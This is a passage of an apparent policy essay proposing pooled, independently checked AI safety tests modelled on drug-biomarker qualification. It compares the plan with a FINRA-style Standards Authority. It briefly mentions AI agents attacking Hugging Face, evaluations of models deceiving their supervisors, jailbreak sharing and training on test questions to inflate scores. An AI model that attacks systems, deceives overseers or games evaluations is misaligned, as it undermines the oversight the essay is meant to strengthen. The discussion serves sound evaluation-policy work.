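Developers would have to share their tests with each other to check the tests as well as the models. OpenAI would run Anthropic's test on its own models, Anthropic would run OpenAI's, and both would compare the results with the same independent measure. The Forum's 2025 agreement could be the legal basis if its members amended it to include the quality of a company's tests as a permitted subject. Members of the NIST consortium would need a side agreement. Either arrangement should eventually cover unreleased models, because a warning is most useful before the public can use the model.

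### A store of results that no developer controls

Two companies can exchange safety test results by email, but when five or six share them, someone has to put the results into a common format, check them and decide who may see what. C-Path does this for its Alzheimer's database, but nobody does it for AI safety tests. A university or a new nonprofit could do it, as long as it sells no models and developers don't fill its board.

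No existing agreement covers such a store, and some terms that developers like would rule it out. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, discussed requiring each tester to delete the other company's data. Nobody could then redo the analysis later, the way the FDA's reviewers redid Merck's. Developers would need a new contract that lets the keeper hold each model's result on each test question and says when outsiders may see it.

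The Paris call for AI safety and security, an international declaration from November 2026, is a small step in this direction. Its signatories plan a public repository of non-sensitive information from AI risk assessments, in a standard format that makes models easier to compare, according to Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft signed the declaration, which isn't binding. Google, Meta and the US government had not signed, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Such a repository would contain developers' conclusions about their models, but checking those conclusions requires the underlying data, which are mostly sensitive.

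That sensitivity is the best argument against a store. A thief who broke in once could take the attacks that work on every leading model. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents shows that the thief could be an AI agent.

The developers could instead keep their data on their own systems. The keeper would send the same analysis to each company, which would run it and return only the totals. CAISI's project with OpenMined on confidential evaluation might supply the technology. This arrangement would be much safer but a weaker check, because the keeper couldn't read individual cases and notice something the analysis didn't cover. A reasonable compromise would be for each developer to keep the data on a model until it retires that model, and then move the data to the store.

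### An invented example with forty models

This example and its numbers are invented. Five developers want to know whether a cheap automated test can tell which AI models would help an untrained person break into a computer network. Each supplies eight models, including some old and unfinished versions. An independent study has already measured how often volunteers with access to each model broke into a practice network. Four of each developer's models are above the agreed danger level and four are below it.

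The developers then run the automated test on all forty.

| Developer | Dangerous models flagged | Other models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| B | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| C | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| D | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| E | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| All five | 18 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

The test caught 90% of the dangerous models, but there were only twenty of them, so the true rate could be quite different. A 95% Wilson interval, a standard way to calculate which true rates fit a small sample, runs from about 70% to 97%. The false alarm rate was 15%, with an interval from about 5% to 36%.

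Developer A, working alone, would have seen a score of four out of four. The interval for that score runs from about 51% to 100%, so A's result also fits a test that misses nearly half of all dangerous models. Pooling the developers' results narrows the interval considerably. It also shows that the test does badly on E's models, which A, B, C and D could not have discovered by testing more of their own. Perhaps E's models solve problems in a way that the test doesn't detect.

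The interval for the pooled result is still too narrow, because the Wilson formula treats the twenty dangerous models as independent cases. Models from one developer usually share training data and methods, and some may be versions of the same model. If the test works on one of A's models, it will probably work on A's others. In the extreme case, where each developer's four dangerous models always give the same result, the twenty models provide no more information than five would.

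Statisticians correct for this with the intraclass correlation, ρ, which measures how alike the members of a group are. It is 0 if models from one developer are no more alike than models from different developers, and 1 if models from one developer always give the same result. With n models in groups of m, the effective number of independent cases is roughly n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ). For the dangerous models in the table, ρ is about one third, so the effective number is 20 / (1 + 3 × ⅓) = 10. The interval then widens to about 60% to 98%.

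Five developers are too few to estimate ρ well, so this is only a rough correction. It still suggests inviting new developers, because a sixth developer with four dangerous models would add more information than four more dangerous models from A. Models from different developers may still be alike if one developer trained its model on the answers of another's.

The group would also need a rule about which models developers supply, since a developer could otherwise leave out models that make its own test look bad. The rule could require, for example, the last eight models each company finished.

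The chance that a flagged model is dangerous also depends on how common dangerous models are, so the 90% can't be read as that chance. In the example, 18 of the 21 flagged models were dangerous, but only because half of all the models were. If 10 out of 100 new models were dangerous, the test would flag nine of them and about 13 or 14 of the harmless ones, so most of its alarms would be false. Developers can use a test like this to choose which models to study more closely, but its results can't justify banning a model.

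### An official statement of what the test may be used for

The last addition is a statement from a public body that sets out what the test may be used for. For the invented test, it might read:

> A developer may use this test to decide which text-based AI models need a full study with volunteers before release. The developer must run the test with the model's safeguards switched off. A model that scores above the cut-off needs the study. A score below the cut-off does not show that a model is safe, and the developer must still do its other checks. This statement does not cover models from Developer E, groups of agents working together, or models trained on the test's questions. It expires after twelve months.

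The statement is narrow for the same reason the FDA's decision on rats was. The test missed two dangerous models out of twenty, so a low score can't justify releasing a model. The public body could widen the permitted use later if more data supported it.

CAISI could publish such a statement without a new law, just as NIST publishes guidelines. It is better placed than the consortium to check the evidence because its separate agreements with five developers let it run the test on their models. It would have to start publishing its research again and be free to reject a test that the companies or the White House liked. The consortium's rule against evaluating commercial products shouldn't prevent this, because the statement would be about a method rather than a model.

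A statement from CAISI would carry more weight if a law required tests. InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026) describes two bipartisan proposals in Congress that would do this. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to submit new models to independent evaluators. A second bill, still in preparation in September, would let the Commerce Secretary have models tested before release. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, so it might well be asked which tests to use. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that on 30 November Anthropic's Dario Amodei also asked Congress to require risk assessments and to let the government halt a model too powerful to contain.

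California may act first. One recent state law sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models, and another creates a register of AI auditors. On 18 November 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations that go further. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes a plan for the state itself to set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and use. If the legislature agrees, a state agency will have to decide which tests are acceptable. This would be much like qualification, but the agency would have no obvious source of data from rival companies unless someone had already pooled them.

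### Models change within months

The first serious objection to copying the drug model is that it is slow. Even C-Path's quickest qualification, for the rat markers, took two years. Amodei says that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and calls his own company's six-week delay of a new model very substantial. Developers might have replaced every model in the study by the time a public body accepted a test.

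Much of the kidney project's time went into work that AI testing doesn't need. Researchers had to dose rats, wait and examine tissue, while an automated test can run on forty models within days and on each new model as it appears. The statement can also expire after a year, so the public body only has to decide whether the test is good enough for now. If Congress adopted Amodei's proposal to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest models to train new ones, developers would have time to run an accepted test but not to develop one.

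The reply works less well for the study with volunteers. At thirty people per model, testing forty models would require 1,200 volunteers, and each new model would require thirty more. Developers also want to use the test on models more capable than any in the study, and it may fail in new ways on those models.

One remedy is to limit the statement to models about as capable as those in the study. Capability might be measured by perplexity, which gauges how well a model predicts the next piece of text (lower is better). Rosario (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* that the scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed perplexity as part of the basis for common limits on development. The statement could lapse for any model with a perplexity far below that of the models in the study. Perplexity is only a rough guide, however, because two models that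 predict text equally well may differ in how well they break into networks.

### AI has no microscope

A pathologist could check a test for kidney damage by examining the rat's kidney. Developers can't check a test for catastrophic misuse this way, because they would have to wait for a catastrophe. Without an independent measure of harm, they can find out whether their tests agree with one another, but tests that agree may all be wrong.

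Defenders of the drug model can point out that its gold standard was also unreliable. The pathologists often disagreed about the same slides, yet the project still produced useful markers. For some dangers, AI researchers can also observe a safe version of the harm. For example, they can test whether a model helps someone break into a practice network, which gives a clear result. In biology, volunteers could attempt harmless laboratory tasks that require the same skills as dangerous ones, though experts may disagree on how closely the tasks match.

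This answer works well for what a model can do but poorly for what it tends to do. To test whether a model would deceive its supervisors, developers can invent situations that encourage deception, as Anthropic did in 2025, but nobody knows how often such situations arise in real life. Bowman and colleagues started from 250 prompts that they called "fairly arbitrary" and warned that the absolute scores had no meaning. OpenAI likewise warned that its results don't directly represent misbehaviour in the real world. Until someone finds an independent measure of deception, a consortium could only compare tests for it, and a public body would have nothing to qualify.

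This is probably the strongest objection, and the AI bodies should choose their first subject based on it. Cyberattacks are a better choice than biology because the harm is easier to observe, and both are much better than deception.

### Few developers have the data

A consortium needs data from several companies, and only a handful develop the most capable AI models. If one of five developers refuses to take part, the consortium loses a fifth of the evidence. Code names also protect a company less in a small group. Merck could hide the identity of a compound, but a developer's rivals might recognise its model from its writing style.

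However, the kidney project got nearly all its data from two companies. A small group can therefore do useful work if it does not overstate what its data prove.

AI researchers also have a source of data that drug companies lack. Many developers release their models for anyone to download. Testers can run these models with the safeguards removed, without asking the developer. Such models could fill gaps in the study and make it harder for one company to block it. They wouldn't fully replace the missing developer's models, as E's results in the example show.

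### A published test can be trained on

Unlike a rat in a kidney test, an AI model can be trained on the questions of a safety test. The model then gets a good score but may be as dangerous as before. Developers may even do this by accident, because questions published on the internet may end up in the training data. C-Path's markers were useful because everybody could read how they worked, so this problem affects one of the main benefits of C-Path's approach.

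Test designers can publish the method and a few sample questions and keep the rest secret. An outside body would run the secret part and replace its questions regularly. If a program invents new situations each time, as Anthropic's agent does, they are harder to memorise than a fixed list, though a developer could still train a model against the program.

Because the questions would be secret, a small developer outside the group would have to ask for a test instead of running one, and outsiders couldn't easily tell whether the questions were any good. Someone other than the test's designers should therefore be able to inspect them, as the FDA's reviewers could inspect data that were not public.

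The Forum already has a version of this problem, because its members may train their models on the jailbreaks they receive. A company that has done so can no longer use the same jailbreaks to test how well its safeguards resist new attacks. If the Forum wants to compare its members' safeguards, it will have to withhold some jailbreaks until after the comparison, and only then share them so that members can fix the weaknesses. Even a short delay would be hard to defend for a dangerous jailbreak that is already circulating among criminals.

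### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly want to create a different kind of body, a Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that supervises American brokerage firms.

The idea became prominent in July 2026. *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a US-led body that would examine advanced models before release and could slow the industry if needed. Later that month, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* said that industry and the administration could soon agree on such a regulator.

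The White House drafted an executive order for a public-private body, but the plan stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia publicly opposed it. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first. This account comes from 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a detailed Chinese summary of a report by The Information.

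That report, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, appeared on 24 September. It relied on unnamed people familiar with the plan. They said the companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

Claims that the authority has already launched are unconfirmed. OpenAI said publicly on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). But at the end of September the authority was still a plan with a tentative name (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026), and none of the three companies appears to have announced a launch since.

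The planned authority would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting incidents, spell out how developers should keep their earlier voluntary promises, and certify auditors. The working group had not decided whether the authority should run tests itself. Some members thought CAISI had too few resources for the growing amount of testing and wanted to add to its capacity.

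Membership was also an open question. According to 李, Meta and many developers of downloadable models would probably be outside the first round of evaluations, but the authority's standards could cover them once their models reached a capability threshold set by the authority. A company left out of the authority could therefore be judged by a standard that three of its competitors had written.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic already have the Forum, so they evidently want something it doesn't provide. This is most likely authority over testing, since the Forum can only make recommendations. One sceptic who had worked with the Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by creating another organisation.

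### How a self-regulator differs from a neutral broker

FINRA is a self-regulator, an organisation through which an industry makes and enforces rules for its own firms, but the government backs and oversees it. Federal law requires nearly every firm that sells securities to the public to join. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, must approve most of FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. People from outside the industry outnumber industry representatives on FINRA's board.

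The planned authority would copy FINRA's tasks without this support, at least as reported.

| | C-Path | FINRA | Standards Authority, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main task | Collect evidence on a method | Make and enforce rules for brokers | Set standards for tests, incident reports and auditors |
| Who has to join | Nobody | Nearly all firms that sell securities to the public | Undecided |
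| Who can overrule it | The FDA, on whether a method is acceptable | The SEC | No government body |
| Power over members | Very little | Fines, suspension and expulsion | Not set out |

A broker who breaks FINRA's rules can lose the right to do business, but a developer that left the Standards Authority could keep selling its models unless customers or a later law required membership. Without legal backing, the authority would be closer to the Forum than to FINRA. It would also face the usual antitrust questions if it tried to keep a competitor's model off the market.

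Even a self-regulator with full powers does a different job from a neutral broker. C-Path can't punish a company for what it learns, so a company risks little by admitting that its test failed. FINRA, a self-regulator, decides whether a firm has broken the rules. An AI developer would be careful about what it told a body like that, because an admission could start an investigation.

The strongest case for the Standards Authority is that it could require American developers to test their models, which federal law does not. If the three companies agreed by contract to pass certain tests before release, with penalties for breach, they would have a reason to want those tests to be reliable. The scientific advisers under discussion include Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, so the authority might also have people who can recognise a poor test.

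But a self-regulator needs someone else to tell it when its tests are bad. If the authority wrote a test, certified the auditors who used it and depended on the companies that had to pass it, everyone involved would have reasons to keep an easy test. The companies could reduce this danger by giving outsiders a majority on the board, as FINRA does, and by using only tests that a separate group, designed like C-Path, had checked against data from all the companies. The authority would then require the companies to use the evidence that group produced.
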